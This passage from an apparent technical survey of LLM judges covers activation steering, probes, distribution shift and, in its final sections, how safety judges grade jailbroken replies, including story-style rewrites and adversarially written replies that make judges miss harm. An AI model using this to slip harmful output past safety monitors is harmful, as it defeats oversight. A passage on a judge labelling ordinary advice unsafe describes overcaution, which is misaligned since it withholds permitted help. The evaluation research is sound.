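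A program can also change the judge's activations and let it finish its computation, rather than read a grade from them. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) does this to make a judge's scores match the full distribution of human ratings. For example, if two of three people give an answer a 4 and one gives it a 2, the judge should assign a probability of two thirds to the 4 and one third to the 2.

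The method has six steps:

1. The frozen judge processes a fixed prompt, and a program records its activation *h* at one layer and the probability of each possible rating.
2. For each training item, the program finds a small change to *h* that makes the rating probabilities match the human ratings.
3. It finds a few directions, usually eight, that account for most of these changes.
4. A small linear model learns how far to shift each item along those directions. Its inputs are *h* and the judge's original scores for the possible ratings. The new activation is *h*′ = *h* + αV*a*, where V holds the directions, *a* holds the distances and α sets the overall strength.
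5. The remaining layers process *h*′ with their weights unchanged. The program compares the resulting probabilities with each person's rating and adjusts V and the linear model to reduce the error.
6. For a new item, the program predicts the shift, applies it and runs the remaining layers again. It needs no human ratings of that item.

For ordered grades, the error in step 5 is the ranked probability score. For a scale from 1 to K, it is

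S = Σ (F(*k*) − 1[*y* ≤ *k*])²,

with the sum over *k* = 1 to K − 1. F(*k*) is the judge's probability of a rating of *k* or lower, and 1[*y* ≤ *k*] is 1 if the person's rating *y* is *k* or lower and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the judge gives ratings of 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so F(1) is 0.2 and F(2) is 0.7. If the person chose 2, the score is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. If the person chose 3, it is 0.2² + 0.7² = 0.53. Averaging this error over several people rewards a judge for reproducing their disagreement.

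Lyu and colleagues tested the method on 14 benchmarks. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure the gap between the judge's probabilities and the human ratings. As they compute it, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.83. The correlations below are with average human scores on the 11 benchmarks that have ordered grades. The judge was Qwen2.5 7B.

| Method | Distance from human ratings | Spearman correlation |
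|---|---|---|
| Unchanged judge | 0.565 | 0.449 |
| Best correction of the output alone | 0.377 | Not given |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 | 0.579 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.338 | 0.630 |

Steering did better than the best output correction in 46 of 52 comparisons across four judges. But with Qwen2.5 7B, the output correction, a regression on the judge's rating probabilities, achieved 88% of steering's reduction in distance. Part of that reduction probably comes from learning which ratings are common, since about 85% of human ratings on two of the benchmarks are a 5. None of the baselines predicts the average spread of ratings for every item, which would help measure that part.

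Predicting the same spread every time wouldn't rank the answers, so it can't by itself explain the higher correlation. The best other method that left the weights unchanged reached 0.474, but it used at most 1,500 labelled items per benchmark, while steering used the full training sets of up to 14,190 items. With 100 labels, steering was better than the output correction on one of three benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two.

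A better prompt sometimes recovered much of the same information. Llama 3.1 8B had an average correlation of 0.342 with the plain prompt, 0.448 with G-Eval's prompting method and 0.502 with steering. When it compared pieces of code, the correlations were 0.002, 0.350 and 0.362, so G-Eval achieved almost all of steering's gain without changing the activations. G-Eval helped Qwen2.5 7B much less, raising its average from 0.449 to 0.468.

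Steering trains about 88 times fewer parameters than fine-tuning, but it doesn't save much time. On the largest set of helpfulness ratings, steering took about 189 minutes and fine-tuning took 210 to 240. Step 2 took about two hours of the steering time and may be unnecessary, since starting from random directions worked about as well in the one test of this.

### Does the judge "know" more than it writes?

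A whole-number score discards information that the model has computed. But the output probabilities often retain that information, so the loss alone doesn't show that the activations contain a better verdict.

Lyu and colleagues found that shifting a test item's activation at one layer, using that item's own human ratings, cut the average distance from 0.565 to 0.179. This shows that the output is easy to change, but not that the activation already encoded how people would rate the item, because there were thousands of numbers to adjust and only three to six possible ratings. They themselves treat the result as motivation for their method.

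A simpler explanation for a probe's success is that it learns patterns specific to its dataset. Activations also represent a text's length, topic and tone, and training gives weight to any of these that predict the labels. If the graders preferred long answers, a probe can learn to score long answers higher and so agree with the graders more often than the judge's written scores do, even though the activations contain no better assessment of the answers' quality.

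*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that probes on small models predicted a large model's scores better than the small models' written grades did. It argues that using a simple probe "ensures that any predictive signal reflects the model's own semantics". But a simple probe can still use length or tone if the model represents them as directions in its activations.

When Lyu and colleagues trained steering on one benchmark and tested it on another, the results were much as this explanation predicts. Steering's average error was 0.850, compared with 0.473 when training and test data came from the same benchmark and 1.096 for the unchanged judge. The output correction transferred better, with an error of 0.732. What steering learned from the activations was therefore largely specific to each benchmark.

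However, Girrbach and colleagues found that in pairwise comparisons, probes trained on strong and weak models' answers scored within a point of those trained on GPT-4's preferences. Because the labels came from different sources, the habits of one set of graders can't easily explain the similarity. Both kinds of probe might have learned to recognise quality, or just the style of strong models.

Other comparisons are mixed. LAGER, a 2025 method that combines a judge's score predictions from all its layers, reportedly agrees with people better than the final layer alone. When Lyu and colleagues tried it, the average correlation rose slightly for Llama and fell slightly for Qwen. In *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), which had models judge whether documents were relevant to a query, Qwen2.5 7B's written judgments beat its probes, but which did better varied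 among other models. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) intervenes on activations in 41 judges to test whether the preference in the human labels is preserved through the output stage.

A more direct test would fit three regressions to the same human labels. One would use the judge's output probabilities, another its activations after a grading prompt, and the third its activations after the same text with no request to grade it. If the two regressions on activations did equally well, they would be using information about the text rather than a judgment the model hadn't expressed in its score. Girrbach and colleagues tried four prompts for producing activations, but all four asked for a judgment.

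Most of the improvement seems to come from avoiding rounding and from learning how a particular group of people grades. The activations may also hold a judgment that the written score leaves out, but these studies don't establish how much it adds. They also don't separate out the items where the judge's written reasons missed an error, which is where a probe would be most useful. With an open-weight judge, a sensible order is therefore to try the output probabilities first, then correct them with human labels, and use a probe only if it beats that correction on new data.

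## Which methods still work on data unlike their examples?

People usually want a judge to grade outputs that nobody has graded, and these may differ from the outputs used for tuning. For example, by the time a company has collected a few hundred human grades, its customers may be asking about something else, or a different model may be writing the replies. How much the old grades help depends on what has changed and how the judge uses them.

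### What can change

Take the company whose support chatbot has to apologise before it explains a problem. Five kinds of change could make its graded examples out of date:

- New questions: customers start asking about a product that the company didn't sell before.
- A new model being graded: the company replaces the chatbot, and the new one has a different style and makes subtler mistakes.
- A new domain: the company uses the same judge for a chatbot that gives medical advice.
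- A new rubric: the company decides that a reply can pass without an apology.
- A new judge: the provider withdraws the judge model, and the company switches to its successor.

Several of these often happen together, for example when a better chatbot attracts harder questions. Changing the judge leaves the outputs the same, so it isn't strictly a distribution shift, but the old judge's accuracy figures no longer apply.

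### Why a random split hides the problem

Researchers usually test a judge on a random fifth of the graded outputs and use the rest for tuning. Every chatbot and topic then appears in both parts, so the test measures only how well the judge grades outputs from chatbots and topics already in the tuning data.

Suppose people have graded 400 replies, 100 from each of four chatbots, and a regression has learned only to recognise which chatbot wrote a reply. It gives each reply the grade that most of that chatbot's replies received. A judge with a fixed prompt is right about 75% of the replies from every chatbot. The last three columns show accuracy:

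| Chatbot | Replies that pass | Regression, random split | Regression, chatbot left out | Fixed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 90% | 75% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 75% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| D | 20% | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| Average | 65% | 80% | 65% | 75% |

On the random split, the regression looks better than the judge. If the team fits it without chatbot D's replies, the regression has no examples from D and predicts the most common grade among the other three chatbots, which is a pass. It therefore passes every reply from D, the worst chatbot. The 65% average partly hides this, so a team should look at the result for each group.

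This procedure is called leave-one-group-out testing. The team groups the data by what it expects to change, removes one group, tunes on the others and grades the removed group, then repeats this for every group. It has to remove the group before any step that uses the grades, including filling the example store, choosing the ridge penalty and rewriting the prompt. If the four chatbots answered the same questions, a search could still retrieve another chatbot's reply to the question being tested. To test on new questions, the team therefore has to remove all replies to those questions as well.

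The number of groups limits the result's precision. The regression's four accuracies in the left-out column have a standard deviation of 31 points, so their average has a standard error of 31/√4, or about 16 points, even though the test covers 400 replies.

*ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) is a German benchmark of 16,572 answers to 112 school science and maths questions. One test set contains all 3,096 answers to 22 questions that were held out of the training data. A second contains 2,695 new answers to questions that do appear in the training data. Comparing a grader's scores on the two sets shows how much it depends on having seen the question. But only two of the held-out questions, with 470 answers between them, are about physics, so a grader's physics score may be a poor guide to how well it grades other physics questions.

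### What each method should lose

A fixed prompt with a good rubric should lose the least accuracy on unfamiliar data, because its rule is written out and doesn't depend on which outputs people graded. If the rule changes, someone can edit the prompt. Prompts written by an optimiser are riskier because they can overfit to their tuning examples, as RAND suspected its own had. A prompt may also need retesting when the judge changes. The extra sentence about maths that helped GPT-5.4 made Claude Sonnet 4.6 less accurate.

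But a judge may still fail to apply a rule that is in its prompt. Each question in ALICE has its own rubric, and Sun and colleagues trained models to score how well each rubric level's description fits an answer and pick the best match. Unlike a classifier with a fixed set of labels, such a model can grade a new question that has different levels. Language models given a prompt without graded examples generally did worse than the trained models, particularly at grading specific concepts and skills.

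Retrieval depends on having similar examples in the store. If there are none, the search still returns the five nearest, however distant, and the judge may treat them as relevant. Setting a minimum similarity would let the program leave them out and rely on the rubric. If the rubric changes, some of the stored grades will be wrong until people correct them. Changing the judge does less harm, because people assigned the grades and the new judge can use the same store.

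Regression is the most likely to fail on data unlike its examples, because it learns whatever correlated with their grades. If the apologetic replies that got high grades were also short, it could give low grades to longer apologies from a new chatbot. It also has to be fitted again for a new judge model, because another model's activations mean different things and often contain a different number of values.

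### A probe moved to another benchmark

*Opening LLM Judges* shows that a probe can improve results greatly on familiar data but do badly elsewhere. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested 50 open-weight judges on pairs of answers. They applied each model's own final output step to the activations at every layer to see which answer the judge would pick at that point. They then combined the results, one number per layer, in a logistic regression. This probe had only 41 parameters for a judge with 40 layers.

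In one experiment, they used the same 256 human labels to fit the probe and to fine-tune the judge with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. These are the average accuracies for four judges:

| Benchmark | Judge's verdict | Probe | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 43.7% | 77.4% | 88.1% |
| JudgeBench | 54.7% | 53.7% | 53.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 66.7% | 59.2% | 75.3% |

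On LLMBar, the probe gained three quarters as much as fine-tuning did, without changing the judge. Neither method helped on JudgeBench, where the judge has to find a subtle error in reasoning or knowledge. On PKU-SafeRLHF, which has pairs labelled for safety, the probe lost 7.5 points while LoRA fine-tuning gained 8.6, although the paper describes the probe's result as flat.

Fine-tuning did worse in another test. Mukherjee and Sitaram retrained all the weights of Mistral Small 24B on 3,349 labels from several benchmarks, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 65.9% overall and from 71.6% to 56.9% on the safety pairs. A probe fitted to the same labels reached 75.3% overall and 70.7% on the safety pairs. They didn't tune the training settings, so this is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general, but it shows that retraining can make a judge worse on one kind of item while making it better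 on another.

In all these tests, the probe's training labels came from the benchmarks it was tested on. A probe trained on LLMBar lost 0.29 in accuracy when applied to RewardBench 2. The drop seems to be measured from the accuracy of the judges' own verdicts, which were right 62% of the time in a single order and 68% when averaged over both orders. If so, the probe was right less than 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In a leave-one-benchmark-out test, the probe beat the verdicts on only one of eight benchmarks.

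One better result came from a probe trained on several datasets together, which gained 3 points on a dataset left out of training (confidence interval 1.6 to 7.6). Varied training data may therefore help, but this gain is much smaller than the 34 points on LLMBar.

Probes lost less accuracy when moved to a new judge than when moved to a new benchmark. Probes were trained on 49 judges and applied to the remaining one without any of its labels. They were 7.7 points more accurate than that judge's own verdicts on LLMBar, but 0.7 points less accurate on JudgeBench and 3.1 points less accurate on RewardBench 2.

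### How well length predicts the label

Mukherjee and Sitaram also propose a way to predict where a probe will help. They train a classifier using only the lengths of the two answers, and call its accuracy on pairs left out of training the surface-confound score. A score of 0.5 means that length doesn't help predict the label, and a score of 1 means that it predicts the label perfectly.

The table gives the accuracy on each of the eight benchmarks, averaged over the 50 judges. Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and HH-RLHF contains preferences about helpful and harmless replies.

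| Benchmark | Confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 |
| Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 |
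| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 |

The higher the confound score, the more the probe improved on the single-order verdict (rank correlation 0.90, permutation test p = 0.005). On the five benchmarks with the lowest scores, showing the judge both orders and averaging achieved at least most of the probe's gain without labels. The paper suggests using a probe when the score is at least about 0.75.

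A high score may indicate that superficial features distort the judge's verdict on a benchmark while its activations still contain a better assessment. But it also means that a probe can do well just by learning to use answer length. In the adversarial LLMBar pairs, always choosing the shorter answer is right 80% of the time, more often than the probe in the table.

To separate the two explanations, Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features from the activations. The LLMBar probe's accuracy fell from 0.758 to 0.610, so about half of its gain over the two-order verdict remained. A stronger probe, fitted to a 48-number summary of the activations at each layer it used, fell from 0.846 to 0.686. Both probes scored close to 0.5 with shuffled labels. The activations therefore contain useful information beyond the nine features, but a probe trained in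 the ordinary way also uses the shortcut.

This shortcut could explain the failed transfer between the two benchmarks with the highest confound scores. A probe that learned to prefer short answers would do worse than guessing on a benchmark where the right answer is usually longer. The confound score doesn't record the direction of the bias, so high scores on two datasets don't indicate that a probe will transfer between them. A team can check the direction with a small graded sample of the new data.

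The score also has less support as a general predictor than the high correlation suggests. Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the experiment with a different random seed and found a correlation of 0.95, but on the same eight benchmarks. The repeat shows that the measurements are stable, but it doesn't test whether the rule works on other benchmarks.

They also tested two sets of single answers in Indian languages, where they expected a probe not to help, and it did not. However, the judges' own scores had almost no correlation with human scores on these sets (−0.006 and 0.013). The judges may have been unable to grade the answers, which would have left nothing for a probe to recover.

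### Updating the examples instead of the model

When the data shifts, a team can add new examples to the store a model retrieves from, without further training. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Class-RAG* with a safety classifier developed at Meta. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to label each request as safe or unsafe after reading the two most similar safe requests and the two most similar unsafe ones from the store. The original store had 7,050 examples from CoPro, the dataset used for training.

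The classifier's score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of flagged requests that are unsafe as the cutoff for flagging becomes more lenient. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of all requests that are unsafe. The classifier scored 1.000 on CoPro's test data, even on a split labelled out-of-distribution, but 0.229 on I2P++, a dataset from another source.

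Class-RAG's score on I2P++ is close to random. The dataset combines about 4,700 unsafe requests to image generators with about 25,000 photo captions that Chen and colleagues assumed were safe, so a random ranking would score about 0.16. The same model fine-tuned without retrieval scored 0.165. On UD, another outside dataset that seems to resemble CoPro more closely, Class-RAG scored 0.917.

Chen and colleagues then added 1,691 examples from the validation parts of I2P++ and UD, without retraining the classifier. The score rose to 0.791 on I2P++ and 0.985 on UD. The next table gives averages over the plain requests and eight disguised versions, with changes such as typos and extra punctuation:

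| Test set | No examples | Four from the original store | Four from the updated store |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2P++ | 0.303 | 0.235 | 0.677 |
| UD | 0.932 | 0.914 | 0.974 |

Using examples from the wrong source gave slightly worse results than using no examples on both datasets, as we would expect if distant neighbours mislead the classifier. Adding only 212 examples raised the I2P++ average to 0.501, achieving 60% of the gain from adding all 1,691.

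The updated store contained examples from the same datasets as the test items. This removed the shift, so the result doesn't show that the classifier could handle it. I2P++ also labels every caption safe and every I2P request unsafe, so a classifier could do well by recognising which source a request resembles. Retrieval from a store containing both sources makes that easy. The improvement could be much smaller on a real stream of mixed requests.

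Chen and colleagues also reversed every label in the original store and removed the explanations, which is like an extreme change of rubric. The classifier then labelled 99.5% of the safe requests unsafe, but it changed its verdict on only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. Updating the store could therefore make this classifier stricter much more easily than more lenient.

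The most useful lesson for a frozen judge is that adding examples can change its grades quickly. The effect may differ in size, because Chen and colleagues had trained their classifier to use retrieved examples. However, the models in Yao and colleagues' refund experiments followed the labels of similar cases without such training. A frozen judge also hasn't been trained on CoPro, so it may score better on a new dataset before any examples are added.

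### When newer models write the answers

Replacing the model being graded can make a judge less accurate even if the questions and the rubric stay the same. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using two groups of models that answered the same questions. On a set of olympiad-style maths problems, the older, weaker models were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the newer, stronger ones 42% to 50%. Each test pair had one right and one wrong answer from the same model.

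They fine-tuned three open-weight judges on answers from one group or the other, with three training methods. A judge got a pair right only if it chose the correct answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. These are the maths results for Mistral Small 24B, trained with a method called DPO, which teaches a model to favour good outputs over bad ones:

| Answers being judged | Frozen | Trained on older models' answers | Trained on newer models' answers |
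|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, questions seen in training | 41.0% | 76.6% | 73.8% |
| Older models, new questions | 40.8% | 68.6% | 66.3% |
| Newer models, questions seen in training | 37.7% | 72.2% | 79.1% |
| Newer models, new questions | 38.0% | 65.4% | 69.7% |

Singh and colleagues found that every judge trained on older answers was less accurate on newer ones, which they interpret as a failure to generalise. But on new maths questions, accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points for the fine-tuned judges and 3.5 points for the same models left frozen, so most of the drop seems to come from the newer models' answers being harder to grade. Testing a frozen judge on answers from last year's chatbot may therefore overstate the judge's accuracy on this year's.

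When grading newer models' answers to new maths questions, judges trained on newer models' answers were 4.1 points more accurate on average than judges trained on older models' answers. (The paper's text gives a gain of 7.6 points for the 24-billion-parameter judge trained with DPO, but its table of results implies 4.4.) The gains were smaller on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

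Fine-tuned judges lost accuracy more clearly on new questions. On maths, they were on average 4.9 points less accurate than on questions from their training data, even though the answers were new in both cases. Frozen judges' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points between the two sets of questions, so the new ones weren't much harder. The fine-tuned judges had probably learned something about particular problems, such as their solutions. A frozen judge could gain a similar advantage by retrieving graded answers to the same problem, but would lose it on new problems.

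Fine-tuning still helped after the shift. In the last row of the table, the judge trained on older answers scored 65.4%, compared with 38.0% for the frozen model. All of these models are now old and fairly small, and a strong frozen judge might do much better on the same pairs.

### Testing on a domain left out of training

Some learned corrections still work on a new domain. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) tests Jury-on-Demand, which fits models to predict how reliable each judge will be and uses the predictions to form a jury. For judging relevance in question answering, the test left out one of three data sources at a time. On all three, Jury-on-Demand agreed with the reference scores more closely than a fixed jury or any individual judge did. In another set of tests, it did well on three left-out sources but worse on SummEval.

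When this kind of correction is wrong, the harm may be limited, because judges that have read the output still give the final grade. A regression that replaces the judge lacks this safeguard. In Lyu and colleagues' tests across benchmarks, a correction based on the judge's output probabilities also transferred better than steering its activations. These results suggest that corrections that stay close to the judge's own grades are safer on data unlike their examples, but the methods differ in too many other ways to be sure.

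There is much less evidence on retrieved examples in a frozen judge's prompt. It is unclear whether similar examples still beat random ones when none of the stored examples come from the new domain, or whether a regression on a judge's written reasons works on replies from a model that was not in its training data. Answering both questions would require repeating the earlier comparison of four prompts with a regression added, leaving out one domain or model at a time. The comparison with the plain rubric matters most, because a team can always drop the examples or the regression and use the rubric alone.

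Until such results exist, a team can check its judge directly by grading a sample of the new data. With 100 randomly chosen outputs, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points. That is precise enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, but not a drop of 3.5 points like the one Singh and colleagues found with newer models' answers. Detecting a drop that small would take more than 500 graded outputs, even if the judge's earlier accuracy were known exactly.

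## How well can judges grade harmful replies?

Developers often test a chatbot's safety by sending it harmful requests and having a judge grade the replies. The data keep changing because people find new ways to phrase requests and new models answer in new styles. The harms also vary, from open violence to bad financial advice.

### Refusing, complying and helping

A judge may have to decide whether a reply refuses, whether it tries to comply, or whether its content would really help someone do harm. Suppose a bakery tells its chatbot to keep the recipe for its lemon cake secret, and a user asks for it anyway:

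| Reply | Refuses | Tries to comply | Would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I can't share that." | Yes | No | No |
| B: "Of course! Mix everything with love and bake until golden." | No | Yes | No |
| C: "I can't share that", then the full recipe | In words only | Yes | Yes |
| D: A detailed recipe with ten times too much salt | No | Yes | No |

A program that searches for refusal phrases would count B and D as leaks and miss C, the only reply that reveals the recipe. A judge that looks for an attempt to comply would count all three as leaks. Recognizing that D doesn't reveal the recipe requires some knowledge of baking.

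### HarmBench and StrongREJECT

Two sets of harmful requests from February 2024, each with its own judge, shaped most later work. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. Its main measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a judge decides that the model carried out the behaviour. Many earlier studies searched replies for refusal phrases instead. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the length of the replies could alter success rates measured that way by up to 30%.

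HarmBench fine-tuned a Llama 2 model as its judge and tested it on three kinds of replies that are hard to grade: refusals followed by compliance (like C), harmless paragraphs on random subjects, and harmful answers to a different request. Many earlier judges failed these tests. A plain rubric can also work on this material, since RAND's had low error on HarmBench replies.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, focused on how useful a reply would be. (A jailbreak is a way of presenting a request so that a model answers what it would normally refuse.) Their judge, a frozen GPT-4o mini with a fixed prompt, first writes its reasoning. It then decides whether the reply refuses and rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. A program rescales the two ratings to run from 0 to 1 and computes

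score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

If reply B gets a 1 for being specific and a 2 for being convincing, these become 0 and 0.25, and its score is 0.125. Reply C scores 1 if the judge ignores the opening refusal. Reply D also scores 1 unless the judge notices the salt, because the rubric covers whether a reply is convincing but not whether it would work.

To check the judge, five people rated 1,361 replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak, also on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking:

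| Judge | Average bias | Average error | Error where people scored above 0 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.484 | 0.580 | 0.372 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.161 | 0.197 | 0.761 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench judge | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.239 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.196 | 0.85 |

The search for refusal phrases ranked the jailbreaks almost backwards. Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make its answers worse, so many replies neither refuse nor help.

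Most of the replies in this test were harmless. The moderation tool's error was 0.761 on replies that people scored above 0 but only 0.197 overall, so those replies made up at most about 26% of the total. A judge that scored everything 0 would have had an average error of at most 0.26, far lower than that of the search for refusal phrases. The StrongREJECT rubric clearly did better than such a judge would have, but its error on the replies with some harmful content was still about a fifth of the scale.

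### The same reply in another style

Judges can also react to how a reply is written. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news reports and as stories. People labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels and agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The researchers then ran four judges that developers had fine-tuned for safety. The story style caused the most trouble:

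| Judge | Harmful missed, original | Harmful missed, story | Harmless flagged, original | Harmless flagged, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The HarmBench judge missed 18 harmful replies, up from 6, and its false negative rate rose by 0.24. WildGuard missed only five more than before, which could be chance. The bullet-point style made almost no difference to any judge, so the effect depends on the style as well as the judge.

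These changes weren't meant to mislead judges, but Eiras and colleagues found that when replies were written to do so, some judges missed every harmful one.

### Near chance on replies already flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much larger check, with 6,642 human labels. The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five approaches, from asking directly to automatically searching for a prompt that gets past the model's refusals. People rated each reply from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a 3 or above counted as harmful. They rated whether the model tried to comply, not whether the answer would work, so the salty recipe would count as harmful.

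The human labels cover only replies that a fine-tuned version of the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged. People found 1,437 of these harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies.) Four other fine-tuned judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench judge) then graded the flagged replies.

The four judges were tested on a balanced sample of 2,746 replies, where guessing would be right half the time. Their average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text, but 53% according to one of its captions. Accuracy varied with the attack, the model that wrote the reply and the category of harm. For example, on direct requests, the HarmBench judge was right about 45% of replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B. Some of this variation is due to chance, because each combination of model and attack had only about 137 replies,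 which gives its accuracy a standard error of about 4 points.

Moving the cutoff for calling a reply harmful wouldn't have helped much. For JailJudge on Llama 3.1 8B's replies, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. This area is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful reply higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Averaging several judges' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

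The researchers attribute these results to distribution shift, but how they chose the replies must also matter. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 replies, of which 900 are easy and 100 are the kind that StrongREJECT flags. If it is right on 98% of the easy replies and 55% of the others, its overall accuracy is about 94%. The judge would therefore score very well in an ordinary validation study despite being close to useless in this one. So the result doesn't mean that judges guess at random on all replies, but it is still serious because the flagged replies determine the attack success rate.

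The judges are also fairly old, and all were fine-tuned. The study includes no current general-purpose model with a detailed rubric, so we don't know whether one would do better on the same labels.

### What happens to the rankings

False alarms most inflate the measured success of attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N, one of the five approaches, can sample up to 10,000 replies to a request and is counted as successful if a judge flags any of them. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a judge that catches it but also flags 0.4% of the harmless replies will flag about five replies per 1,000, of which four are false alarms.

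The researchers correct for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also consider harmful. In a hypothetical example, an attack with a reported success rate of 90% and a precision of 0.2 has a corrected rate of 18%, which puts it below an attack with 50% and 0.6, whose corrected rate is 30%. A similar reversal occurred in the tests on Gemma 3 1B, where Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one.

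Rankings of models can go wrong in the same way if the models write in different styles. For example, two models might each comply with half of all harmful requests, one in plain prose and the other in stories. With the error rates that Eiras and colleagues found for the HarmBench judge, the first model's measured success rate would be 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 55%, and the second's would be 0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 39%. The second model would look 16 points safer even though both comply equally often. Multiplying by precision can't fully correct this, because it removes false alarms but doesn't restore missed harms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has no labels for unflagged replies, so it can't show how many harms the judges missed.

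The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged replies to each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged replies are harmful and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of five is harmful is 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%. The true probability is probably lower, because a judge that wrongly flags one reply to a request may wrongly flag the others for the same reason.

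Their other remedy, ReliableBench, is less convincing. It is a set of 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70%, but the researchers chose these requests because the judges had done best on them, so some of the improvement is luck that may not recur with new replies. The benchmark also leaves out the hard requests, so it barely tests judges on harms that are hard to recognise.

The researchers collected 971 of the hardest replies, which at most one of the four judges got right, in a separate set for testing new judges, JudgeStressTest. The judges largely made the same errors. One judge with an overall accuracy of 54% was right only 17% of the time when the other three were all wrong. Some of these replies may have wrong human labels. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the labelling assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels, but mislabelled replies would tend to collect in this set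 because judges that grade them correctly are marked wrong.

### When judges agree only with each other

When researchers have no human labels, they sometimes check whether judges agree with one another or whether a single judge is consistent. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) did both in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. Six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, graded replies by GPT-4o mini on six criteria: refusal, safety, helpfulness, explanation, warnings and cultural sensitivity. The replies answered 300 requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and 56 requests about violence, crime and similar subjects. The researchers also translated everything into five more languages.

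This is how far the judges agreed in English:

| Criterion | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Warnings | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

Krippendorff's alpha for the safety of advice is at the level of chance. Raw agreement was still 74% because most judges labelled nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. The judges disagreed about what counts as safe, which the prompt didn't define.

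Agreement may have been better on violence partly because the task was easier. GPT-4o mini mostly refused those requests or answered with standard disclaimers, so the judges more often had to recognise refusals than assess harmful content.

A judge's consistency can also be poor evidence of its accuracy. GPT-4o mini gave every advice reply the same safety label in all six languages, which made it 100% consistent. Agreement between judges is only slightly better evidence, because judges often make the same errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous on several of the requests where they mostly contradicted the human labels.

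Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected no human labels, so their results can't show which judge was right. But they read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts in English and Hindi, and found it better at detecting what a reply contained than what it lacked. In one case, it rated the Hindi translation of a reply unsafe for lacking warnings, but rated the English original safe. A rubric can reduce this problem by listing the warnings that a reply must contain.

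### Where judges agree with people

Several other studies report good agreement with human labels. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged separately whether each reply refused and whether it gave operationally useful harmful content. On the second question, its kappa with a human annotator who didn't see its labels was 0.86 over 185 replies in English, Chinese and a mixture of languages. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a judge and native speakers applied the same written policy to replies in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, and their kappas on whether a reply was safe or unsafe were 0.81 to 0.84.

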